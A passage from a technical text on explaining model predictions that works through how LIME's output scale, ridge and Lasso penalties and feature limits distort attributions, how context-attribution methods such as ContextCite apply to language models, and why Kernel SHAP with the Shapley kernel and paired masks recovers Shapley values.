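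For example, a spam filter might use logistic regression, a model that is linear in the log-odds. The log-odds of spam start at −4, "prize" adds 5 and "meeting" subtracts 3. The email to explain contains both words, and the filter marks an email as spam if the probability of spam is at least 0.5. The attributions below use the narrower of the two kernels in the earlier $R^2$ comparison, which multiplies a mask's weight by 0.25 for each word removed.

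| Output explained | Neither word | "prize" only | "meeting" only | Both | Attribution of "prize" | Attribution of "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | 1 | −7 | −2 | 5 | −3 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.731 | 0.001 | 0.119 | 0.24 | −0.49 |
| Label (1 = spam) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

"Prize" has the larger weight on the log-odds scale, and "meeting" has the larger weight on the other two. Deleting "meeting" would raise the probability of spam from 0.12 to 0.73 and change the label, while deleting "prize" could lower the probability by at most 0.12. The words don't interact on the log-odds scale, but converting to probabilities creates an interaction, so the words' weights then depend on the kernel. A kernel that counts all samples equally gives probability weights of 0.42 for "prize" and −0.31 for "meeting", so "prize" again has the larger weight.

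With two features, equal weights give the Shapley values. Their difference is $v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$ and their sum is $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Converting log-odds to probabilities preserves the signs of both, so it cannot reverse the ranking of the two words, either by value or by absolute value. This argument fails when the model's output is averaged over many values of an absent feature, because the average probability is not the probability at the average log-odds.

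*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) analyses that case for a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features. Suppose the features contribute to the log-odds with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the average log-odds are 1, and an applicant is exactly average on both features. On the log-odds scale, both Shapley values are zero. The paper's formulas give values of about 0.07 and 0.02 for the probability of acceptance, and 0.24 and 0.09 for the decision to accept. The values for the probability are positive because learning that a feature is average removes the chance that it is very low, which raises the expected probability of acceptance.

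In a simulation of a million cases with these settings, the signs of the Shapley values differed between log-odds and probability in 10.7% of cases, and between log-odds and the accept-or-reject decision in 23.9%. The most important feature differed in 5.5% and 10.8% of cases, respectively. When the features varied very little, log-odds and probability almost always agreed, because the curve that relates them is nearly straight over a short range.

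Kumar and Chandran conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the masked outputs depend on the scale. Reporting the scale resolves the disagreement between explanations. The absolute-error fit is ambiguous in a stronger sense, because it has many solutions even when the masked outputs, weights and loss are fixed. Getting a single answer requires a different loss or an explicit rule for breaking ties. Both problems are distinct from variation between random seeds and from the arbitrary choice between equally good features in feature selection.

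Whether an explanation satisfies local accuracy and consistency depends on the scale of the model's output. Attributions that add up to a difference in log-odds don't add up to the difference in probability. Suppose a classifier has a single feature, which raises the log-odds from 0 to 1 in one version and from 3 to 4.5 in the next. The feature's contribution rises from 1 to 1.5 in log-odds but falls from 0.23 to 0.04 in probability. A lower attribution in the second version would therefore violate consistency in log-odds but not in probability.

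Explanations of large models also depend on the scale, although the evidence comes from gradient-based methods instead of LIME. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explained a language model's answers to 120 questions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The method ranked the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) once for the probability of an output token and once for its log-probability, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47. Using the output token's logit, its raw score, gave a third ranking. In a model with many classes, a logit differs from the log-odds because it leaves out the competing classes, so an input that raises all logits equally gets credit on the logit scale even though it changes no probability.

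Researchers who use gradients disagree about whether probabilities or logits work better. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits, partly because the gradient of the probability vanishes when a model is very confident. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), switching from probabilities to logits lowered the benchmark score in all nine combinations of data set and classifier. LIME needs no gradients, so these results don't establish which scale it should use. But its coefficients on the probability scale are also small when the model is confident. If deleting a word lowers a probability from 0.9999 to 0.999, the probability changes by 0.0009 but the log-odds change by 2.3.

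Log-odds suit a model that adds up evidence on that scale, such as logistic regression, because a linear surrogate can then fit it exactly. But they give a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand the same weight as a rise from 0.09 to 0.91. They are also infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, which a random forest can output when all its trees agree. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that probabilities are easier to communicate. They are also the natural scale for a bank that estimates its expected default rate.

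For a bank that only accepts or rejects applicants, Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the decision itself. But the attributions can jump when an applicant's values change slightly near the threshold. Far from the threshold, every masked output may be the same label, in which case all attributions are zero.

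## Choosing the penalty and the number of features reported

LIME's ridge penalty makes the solution unique when several surrogates fit the masked outputs equally well. It also shrinks every attribution towards zero, and the limit on the number of reported features sets many attributions to exactly zero. Both distort the explanation, even for a model without interactions, which a surrogate without a penalty would reproduce exactly.

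In the additive score from earlier, fever adds 3 points and cough adds 2. The patient has both symptoms, so the output is 5. With neither symptom, it would be 0. Suppose LIME draws 5,000 masks and each symptom is on in half of them by weight, independently of the other.

| Fit | Fever, cough | Intercept (model: 0) | Value at the input (model: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3, 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Ridge, λ = 1, average mask weight 0.001 | 1.67, 1.11 | 1.11 | 3.89 |
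| Ridge, λ = 1, average mask weight 0.0001 | 0.33, 0.22 | 2.22 | 2.78 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.25 | 2, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Only one feature reported | 3, 0 | 1 | 4 |

Every fit below the first row violates both halves of local accuracy. All five surrogates equal 2.5, the average output, at the average mask. Smaller coefficients flatten the surrogate, so its value is too high when both symptoms are absent and too low at the input.

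### Ridge shrinkage and the kernel

LIME's final fit adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the weighted squared loss, with λ = 1. If the features vary independently under the mask weights, the fit determines each coefficient separately. Let $\hat\varphi$ be a feature's coefficient without the penalty. Moving it to $\varphi$ increases the loss by $S(\varphi-\hat\varphi)^2$, where $S=q(1-q)W$, $W$ is the total weight of all masks, and $q$ is the share of that weight on masks that keep the feature. The penalty adds $\lambda\varphi^2$, and the sum is smallest at

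$$\varphi=\frac{S}{S+\lambda}\,\hat\varphi .$$

For a feature kept in half of the weighted masks, $S$ is a quarter of the total weight. If all 5,000 masks had a weight of 1, $S$ would be 1,250 and the penalty would shrink the coefficient by less than 0.1%. With an average weight of 0.001, $S$ is 1.25 and the penalty multiplies the coefficient by 0.56. With an average weight of 0.0001, the penalty multiplies the coefficient by 0.11.

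When Mardaoui and Garreau neglect the penalty, they assume that the average weight is not far below 1. This is true at the default widths but not for a narrow kernel. The next table applies the formula to a data set with ten numerical columns. The calculation leaves out the row that the software adds for the input itself. That row always has weight 1 and reduces the shrinkage somewhat when the other weights are tiny.

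| Kernel width | Average mask weight | Factor on every attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.52 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.78 |
| 0.675 | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |

As the kernel width falls from 1 to 0.5, the penalty goes from irrelevant to dominant. A narrow kernel can therefore reduce every attribution to zero, as it did for Gaudel and colleagues at a width of 0.1.

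LIME remains consistent under a ridge penalty if the weights factor across features. The penalty multiplies each attribution by a positive shrinkage factor that depends only on the masks, so an attribution that rose without the penalty still rises with it, but by less.

When a kernel leaves too little data, a fit without a penalty produces coefficients that vary widely between runs, which warns the user. A penalty keeps the coefficients close to zero in every run, and the user can easily mistake this stable result for evidence that no feature matters. A search for the narrowest stable kernel width, which Kopper recommends, could therefore end at a width where the penalty has removed the explanation.

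Drawing more masks helps because $S$ grows with their number. With an average weight of 0.001, going from 5,000 masks to 50,000 raises the factor from 0.56 to 0.93. It takes less computation to make λ proportional to the total weight, or to replace *Ridge* with ordinary least squares, which the LIME software allows.

### What the Lasso does to attributions

The Lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of their squares. Scikit-learn's version minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times that sum. With many evenly drawn masks, each attribution moves towards zero by 4λ, and any attribution smaller than 4λ in absolute value becomes exactly zero. With λ = 0.25, the attributions of 3 and 2 in the first table become 2 and 1.

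Ridge shrinks large and small attributions in the same proportion. The Lasso instead subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each, so its effect depends on the units of the output. With λ = 0.01, that amount is 0.04, which is enough to remove a word that changes a probability by 0.03 but negligible for a word that changes the log-odds by 2.

This version of the Lasso is also consistent, as are the Banzhaf values that evenly drawn masks give without a penalty. The penalty moves each value toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. This never reverses the order of two values, so an attribution cannot fall when its unpenalized value rises. Interchangeable features still get equal attributions, and null features still get zero.

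The Lasso loses additivity across models as well as local accuracy. If a word's Banzhaf value is 0.03 in each of two models, a penalty of λ = 0.01 sets its coefficient to zero in both. In the sum of the two models, its Banzhaf value is 0.06 and its coefficient is 0.02. Someone who explains the parts of an ensemble one by one could therefore miss a word that matters to the whole ensemble.

### Reporting only the largest attributions

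LIME limits the length of an explanation by selecting $K$ features and refitting the surrogate with only those. For a model that outputs 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both present, the full fit with evenly weighted samples gives each feature a coefficient of 1/2. If the user asks for a single feature, random variation in the sample determines which one LIME selects. The explanation then gives that feature a coefficient of 1/2 and omits the other, though both matter equally to the model. The surrogate's value at the input is also 1/2, while the model's output is 1.

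Symmetry and local accuracy both fail here. Symmetry fails only because of the limit on the number of features, since the Lasso alone would shrink the two coefficients equally. The limit also makes the surrogate less accurate at the input, where the full fit gives 3/4.

Consistency also fails, even for an additive model. Suppose fever adds 3 points and cough adds 2, and LIME reports only one feature, giving fever an attribution of 3. If a revised model adds 4 points for cough, LIME reports cough instead, and fever's attribution drops from 3 to 0 although its contribution hasn't changed. Similarly, if LIME reports ten features, the tenth disappears once the eleventh overtakes it. So when a user compares two versions of a model, a feature missing from one explanation may still contribute to that version's prediction.

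Refitting can also change the coefficients of the features that remain. If the weights factor across features, a feature's coefficient is the same whether or not the others are in the fit, but the weights for text do not factor. Suppose a long document contains "fever" and "cough", which add 3 and 2 to the model's output, and no other word matters. If LIME reports only "fever", the default sampler and kernel give it a coefficient of about 3.4, because the fit adds about a fifth of cough's effect to it. When LIME reports ten words of a long document, each word's coefficient includes about 7% of the combined coefficients of all the omitted words.

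These problems come from selecting features before the final fit. An explainer could instead fit all features once, show the largest coefficients unchanged, and add one line with the total of the rest. For the additive score, this would be "fever 3, all others 2". The list would be as short as before, its entries would sum to the same total, and a feature dropped from the list would not appear to have lost its effect.

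The extra line would be just as useful with Shapley values, which normally give every relevant feature some credit. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that keeping only the largest few values breaks local accuracy. In the additive example, fever's Shapley value is 3, so a list containing only fever accounts for 3 of the 5 points.

### Enforcing a short list and a match at the input together

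Koriche and colleagues measured how much the outputs of LIME's short explanations differ from the model outputs they explain. They trained neural networks on 16 tabular data sets, half for classification and half for regression, and explained ten inputs from each. They converted every column into on/off indicators, between 12 and 1,652 per data set, and generated 5,000 altered inputs per explanation by flipping each indicator with a probability of about 0.27. Each LIME explanation could have at most five non-zero coefficients.

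LIME's surrogate differed from the model's output at the input in all 160 tasks. Some difference is expected, since a least-squares fit rarely passes exactly through any given point, but many of the gaps were large. All outputs lay between −1 and 1, and the average gap per data set went from 0.026 for medical charges, about 1% of the output range, to 0.783 for Nomao, about 39%. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was greater than 1. The class labels are −1 and 1, so this is more than half the distance between the classes, not more than the full distance, as Koriche and colleagues state. A surrogate that errs towards the other class by that much still predicts the wrong class.

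Two features of the experiment probably enlarge the gaps. For classification, the surrogates had to fit the predicted label, which jumps between −1 and 1, instead of a probability. Koriche and colleagues also flipped the indicators independently, including the four that represent ranges of one numerical column, so an altered applicant could have an income in two ranges at once. They did not run LIME without the five-coefficient limit, so the gaps could be due to the limit, the kernel or both.

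Their remedy keeps the squared loss and imposes two conditions on the surrogate. It must equal the model's output at the input, and it may have at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, including the intercept. They compute it in two ways:

- Mixed-integer programming gives each feature a yes/no variable that decides whether its coefficient may differ from zero, and a solver searches for the best combination. With up to 69 indicators, the solver proved its answer optimal in every task. With 149 or more, it did so in only 2 of 60 within the two-minute limit.
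- Iterative hard thresholding starts with an explanation that puts the whole output in the intercept. It repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the loss, then moves to the nearest surrogate that satisfies both conditions. This took at most 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor, and its average loss was never more than 6% above the solver's.

LIME's surrogates often fitted the altered inputs better than the solver's. Measuring error as a quarter of the mean squared difference from the model, LIME's error on Nomao was 0.190 and the solver's was 0.224. LIME's relative advantage grew with its gap from the model's output at the input (a correlation of 0.92), as expected if not matching the model there let it fit better elsewhere. Yet LIME fitted worse than the solver in 56 of the 160 tasks, even though it did not have to match the output. One likely reason is that LIME adds features one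 at a time and can miss the best set of five.

#### What the relevance results measure

Koriche and colleagues care more about relevance error. For a classifier, this is the probability that the model labels a randomly altered input differently from the original, given that the surrogate has the same value for both. For instance, if an explanation of a loan approval cites income and debt, its relevance error is the share of applicants with the same income and debt indicators whom the model rejects.

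LIME's relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 of the 16 data sets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On Nomao, LIME's error was 0.405 and the solver's was 0.225. On a credit data set, they were 0.043 and 0.007. The variation between inputs was often as large as the averages, so the individual ratios are imprecise, but the direction of the difference was nearly always the same. More altered inputs did not help LIME. On the four data sets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods did better with 100 altered inputs than LIME did with 100,000.

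They have a theoretical reason to expect this. If a surrogate matches the model at the original, then on any input with the same surrogate value as the original, its error equals the change in the model's output. Its relevance error is therefore its ordinary error restricted to those inputs. Those inputs include every one that keeps all $k$ selected indicators, so their total probability is at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, where $\sigma$ sets how rarely indicators flip. The relevance error is then at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the ordinary error, or 4.79 times in the main experiment. LIME's ratio on one data set was 5.22, above the bound for a surrogate that matches the model at the original.

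Koriche and colleagues conclude that LIME's relevance suffers because its surrogate does not match the model at the explained input, a mismatch that more data cannot fix. But adding a constant to LIME's intercept would fix it in all 160 tasks, with at most one more non-zero coefficient. The relevance error would not change, because a constant shifts the surrogate's value equally for every input. Unless some coefficients cancel exactly, relevance depends only on which features the explanation includes. The experiment therefore shows that LIME chose less informative features. Requiring a match improves relevance only to the extent that it leads the fit to choose better features.

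#### Why the remedy can still credit the wrong feature

Koriche and colleagues call the match at the input "consistency", but this is unrelated to Lundberg and Lee's property of the same name, which Koriche et al.'s method can violate. The method also does not fix the surrogate's value when every feature is absent, so it secures only half of local accuracy.

Consider again the patient with fever, cough and a rash, whose sickness score depends only on the first two. Suppose all eight masks count equally, which corresponds to $\sigma=0$, one of the settings in the experiments. The surrogate must equal 2 when all three symptoms are present. The best one is

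$$g(z)=3-z_{\text{rash}} .$$

The explanation's value at the input is exactly 2. It has only two non-zero coefficients, so it is also the solution under any limit that allows two or more. But it gives fever and cough coefficients of zero and assigns −1 to the rash, which has no effect. When all symptoms are absent, the explanation's value is 3 and the model's is 0.

The rash gets weight for the same reason as in the earlier fit that left out the empty mask. Forcing a match at the full mask amounts to giving that mask infinite weight, so the features are no longer independent under the weights. Without a binding limit on the number of features reported, this fit is linear in the masked outputs, so the rash's −1 proves it inconsistent. A binding limit adds the other kind of violation, in which a feature disappears because another has grown.

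### Sparse surrogates for language models

Researchers now use surrogates of this kind to find out which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and deletes random subsets of them, with every subset equally likely. For each subset, it computes the log-odds that the model would generate its original response from what remains. It then fits a Lasso to these values, weighting all subsets equally, and returns the coefficients without the intercept. *TracLLM* (2025), which presents a competing method, therefore calls ContextCite a version of LIME with a uniform kernel, and reports that it performs sub-optimally on long contexts.

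ContextCite uses the Lasso to save computation, since each mask requires a run of the language model. In one example, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses only 32 masks. Without a penalty, infinitely many choices of the surrogate's 99 coefficients could fit the 32 outputs. The method assumes that few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked by counting the sources whose removal changes the response's probability at least twofold. In the Antarctica example, two sentences account for most of the response, and their effects nearly add up on the log-odds scale, so a linear surrogate describes them well.

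With unlimited masks, ContextCite would have the properties of the Lasso with even weights, so it would be consistent but not locally accurate. The underlying Banzhaf values generally have the wrong total, but they often rank features much as Shapley values do, as *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes. With 32 masks for 98 sentences, even consistency and symmetry are not guaranteed, because chance correlations between sentences in the sampled masks affect which sentences the Lasso keeps.

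*AttriBoT* (2024), which introduces a faster way to compute the effect of removing each source alone, describes ContextCite as an approximation to these leave-one-out effects. That description holds only when sources contribute separately. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and including either or both raises the log-odds of the response by 4. Removing one has no effect while the other remains, so both have a leave-one-out effect of zero. With evenly drawn masks, ContextCite gives each sentence a weight of 2 before the penalty is applied. These weights would lead a reader to the evidence, whereas the leave-one-out effects would not. The weights also add up to the correct total of 4, but only because the surrogate is 1 too high both when the two sentences are present and when they are absent.

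Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate ContextCite in two ways, and neither would reveal a violation of local accuracy. The first measures how far the response's log-probability falls when the highest-scoring sources are removed, which depends only on which sources those are. The second measures the rank correlation between the summed scores of random subsets of sources and the response's actual probability, and this correlation stays the same if every score doubles or the intercept is wrong. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on these measures, and it ranked a planted malicious instruction first more than 95% of the time. A good ranking is enough for finding such an instruction, but determining how much of the log-odds a sentence accounts for requires local accuracy.

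Later variants keep different properties:

- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the ContextCite fit to single tokens, with λ = 0.01 and fewer masks than tokens, so the same reservations apply.
- Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each new subset in light of earlier results and report needing up to 30% fewer model runs. The distribution of masks then depends on the model, so differences between two models' attributions may come from the masks.
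- *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) abandons the surrogate and approximates all leave-one-out effects directly. Exact leave-one-out effects are consistent but not locally accurate.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a LIME baseline with two choices that a user should avoid. The baseline sets the Lasso penalty by cross-validation, so two models can get different penalties, and a sentence's attribution can be lower for the second model only because its penalty is larger. The paper's printed formula also has no intercept. Suppose a model always outputs 1, whichever of nine sentences the prompt contains. With equal sample weights and a negligible penalty, a surrogate without an intercept gives every sentence an attribution of 0.2, although none has any effect, and predicts 1.8 for the full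 prompt instead of 1.

Consistency affects how to interpret these scores when a model already knows what the context tells it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared attributions before and after fine-tuning a model on some of the material. ContextCite's rankings for the two versions had an agreement of 0.42 for LLaMA 3 8B and 0.39 for Qwen 3 8B, where 1 means identical rankings. They consider this a failure because, in their view, a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its content.

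Lundberg and Lee's consistency property does not require this. Once a model has learned a fact, deleting the sentence that states it changes the output less, so the sentence's marginal contributions fall and its attribution may fall too. A low score is then correct because the model did not need the sentence, even if the sentence is good evidence for the answer. The sparse surrogate does not explain the changed rankings either, since the three other methods in the comparison scored between 0.36 and 0.43 on LLaMA 3 8B without fitting one.

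## Replacing the heuristic weighting with the Shapley kernel

Koriche and colleagues' method makes the surrogate match the model at the input, but it leaves the intercept free and can credit a feature that has no effect. Lundberg and Lee had already proposed a fit that avoids both problems. It keeps LIME's linear surrogate and squared loss, drops the penalty and changes the weights. According to their Theorem 2, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a mask that keeps $s$ of the $M$ features has the weight

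$$w_s=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

The Shapley kernel's denominator is zero at $s=0$ and $s=M$, so the weight is infinite. Any error on the empty or the full mask would make the loss infinite, which forces $\varphi_0=v(\varnothing)$ and $\varphi_0+\sum\varphi_i=v(N)$. Together, these equations express local accuracy. Software cannot use infinite weights, so it imposes the equations as constraints and fits the surrogate to the other $2^M-2$ masks.

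For the sickness score, those other masks are the patient with only a fever and the patient with only a cough, each with a weight of 1/2. The constraints set the intercept to 0 and make the attributions add up to 2. If fever gets $x$, cough gets $2-x$, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12(5-x)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(5-(2-x)\bigr)^2=\tfrac12(5-x)^2+\tfrac12(3+x)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $x=1$, so each symptom gets an attribution of 1, which is its Shapley value. The surrogate is exact for a patient with neither symptom or both, but 4 too low for a patient with only one.

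### Why the fit returns the Shapley values

The result goes back to Charnes and colleagues' 1988 work on least-square values. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper. In *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) give a full proof with Lagrange multipliers and credit Charnes and colleagues for it. A shorter argument compares two features at a time.

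The constraints fix the sum of the attributions, so one can rise only if another falls. At the minimum, shifting a small amount from feature $j$ to feature $i$ must leave the loss unchanged, so the weighted errors over the masks that keep $i$ have the same sum as those over the masks that keep $j$. Masks that keep both features occur in both sums and cancel, which leaves the masks that keep exactly one of the two.

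Let $b_i$ be the weighted sum of $v(S)$ over all masks with $i$, apart from the full one. Each set that contains $i$ but not $j$ has a partner with $j$ in place of $i$, and the surrogate's values on the two differ by $\varphi_i-\varphi_j$. Therefore

$$b_i-b_j=c\,(\varphi_i-\varphi_j),\qquad c=\sum_{s=1}^{M-1}\binom{M-2}{s-1}w_s ,$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the sets of size $s$ that contain $i$ but not $j$. Under the Shapley kernel, every size contributes exactly $1/M$ to this sum, so $c=(M-1)/M$. Averaging over all $j$ gives

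$$\varphi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{M}+\frac{M}{M-1}\,\bigl(b_i-\bar b\bigr),$$

where $\bar b$ is the average of the $b$'s. Each feature starts with an equal share of the total and gets more than that if outputs tend to be high when it is on.

It remains to check what multiplies each masked output. If a set $S$ of size $s$ contains $i$, the factor on $v(S)$ is

$$\frac{w_s(M-s)}{M-1}=\frac{(s-1)!\,(M-s)!}{M!},$$

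and if $S$ lacks $i$, it is

$$-\frac{w_s\,s}{M-1}=-\frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!}.$$

The Shapley formula has the same factors, and the term $(v(N)-v(\varnothing))/M$ supplies those for the full and empty sets.

Among weightings by size, only the kernel and its multiples produce these factors. Published formulas often differ by such a multiple. Some leave out the $M-1$, and others use $1/\binom{M-2}{s-1}$, which is $M$ times the kernel. The difference doesn't affect a fit without a penalty, but it would change the result of a fit with a penalty of fixed size.

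### Weights for four features

Four is the smallest number of features for which the finite weights differ. The last column shows the weights LIME's default kernel for text and images would give the same masks.

| Features kept | Number of masks | Shapley kernel | LIME's default kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.87 |
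| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The lower weight on the middle row matters for consistency. Suppose a model outputs 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all on and 0 otherwise, so feature 4 never affects the output. Feature 4 gets an attribution of 0 under the Shapley kernel, but it would get 1/16 if all 14 masks in the middle three rows counted equally.

LIME's weights rise steadily towards the full input, while the Shapley kernel is symmetric. A mask that keeps one feature has the same weight as a mask that removes one, because a feature is added first in as many orderings as it is added last. Lundberg and Lee plot the kernel for 15 features, where a one-feature mask has 1,716 times the weight of a seven-feature mask. But there are many more seven-feature masks, so the one-feature masks together have only four times the weight of the seven-feature masks together.

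The Shapley kernel's symmetry changes what a "local" explanation means. LIME's kernel is meant to make the explanation describe the model near the input. The Shapley kernel doesn't favor nearby masks, apart from the exact match at the input. Its explanation is local only in that the features left on keep their values from this input.

### Kernel SHAP as an algorithm

Using every mask takes $2^M$ runs of the model, or 1,024 for ten features. With more features, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, Kernel SHAP, works from a sample:

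1. Run the model on the full and the empty mask to get $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$.
2. Draw a size $s$ between 1 and $M-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(M-s))$, then a random set of that size, and run the model on it. Repeat this $n$ times.
3. Set the intercept to $v(\varnothing)$ and replace the last attribution with $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ minus the sum of the others.
4. Find the remaining $M-1$ attributions by ordinary least squares.

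In step 4, every draw gets a weight of 1 because the sampling already follows the kernel. Sarpong and Commey describe Kernel SHAP as both drawing masks according to the kernel and fitting with kernel weights. The weights are correct in their formula, which sums over all masks, but a program that also sampled according to the kernel would apply it twice. In the four-feature example, the null feature would then get −0.05, however many masks the program drew.

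The constraints hold in every run, so Kernel SHAP is locally accurate even with a tiny sample, as long as the fit has a unique solution. Consistency depends on the sample. Suppose the patient again has fever, cough and an irrelevant rash, and the algorithm draws four masks: fever alone, cough alone, rash alone, and fever with cough. The fit gives fever 1.8, cough 1.8 and the rash −1.6. These add up to the correct sum of 2, but the Shapley values are 1, 1 and 0, so a correct sum is no evidence that the individual attributions are close to the Shapley values. With these masks the fit is linear in the model's outputs, so a nonzero attribution for the rash, a null feature, is enough to violate consistency.

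Someone comparing two models can reduce this error by using the same masks for both. The change in an attribution then equals the attribution Kernel SHAP would compute for the difference between the models, so most of the sampling error cancels if the models are similar.

### Bias, variance and when to stop

Covert and Lee examined how quickly the estimates approach the Shapley values. They proved that the estimates converge as the sample grows if the model's outputs are bounded. Statisticians also call this convergence "consistency", but it is unrelated to the consistency property of attributions. It is harder to establish whether the estimates are unbiased, because the solution involves the inverse of a matrix that depends on the sampled masks.

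To avoid this, Covert and Lee devised an unbiased version. The sampling probabilities determine the expected value of that matrix, so their version calculates that value exactly and estimates only the part that depends on the model's outputs. Its variance falls in proportion to $1/n$.

The unbiased version was much worse in practice. The next table shows how many masks each version needed to reach the same error, relative to the fastest. The averages cover 100 predictions per data set.

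| | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired masks | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Kernel SHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired masks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kernel SHAP's bias was negligible. With 256 samples, its average squared bias rounded to 0.0000 on all three data sets for which Covert and Lee report it, while its variance was between 0.0002 and 0.0007. A likely reason for its advantage over the unbiased version is that Kernel SHAP fits an additive model exactly from any sample that determines the coefficients, while the unbiased version does not. Adding 100 to every output of a model leaves Kernel SHAP's attributions unchanged but makes the unbiased ones much noisier, because the larger outputs multiply chance imbalances in how often each feature is on.

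Kernel SHAP has no rule for choosing the number of masks $n$, so Covert and Lee propose one. The algorithm stops when the largest standard error among the attributions is below a fraction $t$ of the gap between the largest and smallest attribution, with $t=0.01$ for example. To estimate the standard errors, it solves the fit separately on batches of $m$ masks, computes the covariance of the results, and multiplies it by $m/n$. This assumes that the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, which Covert and Lee observed in their experiments but did not prove for Kernel SHAP.

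The same assumption can be used to forecast how many masks are needed. If the largest standard error after 1,000 masks is 0.02 and the gap is 0.5, the ratio is 0.04. Reaching a ratio of 0.01 takes 16 times as many masks, or 16,000. In the experiments, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as the sample grew.

The rule works best for large attributions. At the stopping point in this example, a standard error can still be 0.005, so an attribution of 0.004 may have the wrong sign. The rule also fails if all the Shapley values are nearly equal, as they would be for a model that treats its features alike. The gap is then close to zero, and the algorithm may never stop. An absolute limit on the standard error, in units of the model's output, avoids this.

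### Why paired masks help

In paired sampling, whenever the algorithm draws a mask, it also uses the complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask drops. In Covert and Lee's comparison, this made Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average.

The sickness score with a rash shows the effect with only four masks. Suppose the sample pairs the mask that keeps only the rash with the one that keeps fever and cough, and the mask that keeps only fever with the one that keeps cough and the rash. The fit now gives fever 1, cough 1 and the rash 0, which are the exact Shapley values. The unpaired sample, also of four masks, gave the rash −1.6.

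*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains this by splitting the masked outputs into two parts. If $S^c$ is the complement of $S$,

$$v(S)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\bigl(v(S)-v(S^c)\bigr)}_{\text{odd part}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\bigl(v(S)+v(S^c)\bigr)}_{\text{even part}} .$$

The even part is the same for a mask and its complement, and its Shapley values are all zero. It acts as noise in an unpaired sample, but pairing each mask with its complement lets the fit separate it completely from the odd part. The odd part of the sickness score is $z_1+z_2-1$, which is linear, so the surrogate can match it exactly, and its coefficients are the Shapley values.

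Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the same thing happens in any model whose features interact only in pairs. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) generalised this result to all models in *PolySHAP*, showing that Kernel SHAP with paired masks gives exactly the same attributions as a fit that includes a term for every pair of features, provided the sample is large enough to determine that fit. For 14 features, the fit with pairs has 105 coefficients, while paired Kernel SHAP estimates only the 14 attributions. Interactions among three features can still cause errors, because their odd part is not linear.

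Pairing does not always help. Covert and Lee prove that it lowers the variance of their unbiased version if the model meets a certain condition. They also state that the variance of each attribution falls for every model, but their proof covers an intermediate quantity, not the attributions. If complementary masks always have opposite outputs, such as 1 and −1, the second run in each pair adds no information to the unbiased estimate, so pairing doubles the number of model runs needed for the same precision. *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition for its own family of estimators and also finds that pairing can increase the error. For Kernel SHAP itself, pairing helped on every data set that Covert and Lee tried.

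### Estimators from 2024 to 2026

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, change how often the algorithm draws each size of mask. Kernel SHAP draws masks in proportion to their weight in the loss, which they point out is a heuristic. Regression theory recommends drawing rows in proportion to their leverage, a measure of how much each row can influence the fit. They proved that the leverage of a mask of size $s$ is $1/\binom{M}{s}$, so sampling by leverage makes all sizes equally likely. With 15 features, masks that keep or drop a single feature make up a third of the draws in Kernel SHAP and a seventh in their method, Leverage SHAP. The fit then reweights the masks to correct for the new sampling probabilities, so its target is still the Shapley values.

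Leverage SHAP comes with a guarantee. For a fixed probability of failure, a number of model runs proportional to $M\log M+M/\epsilon$ is enough to bring the loss within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of its minimum. This also limits the error in the attributions:

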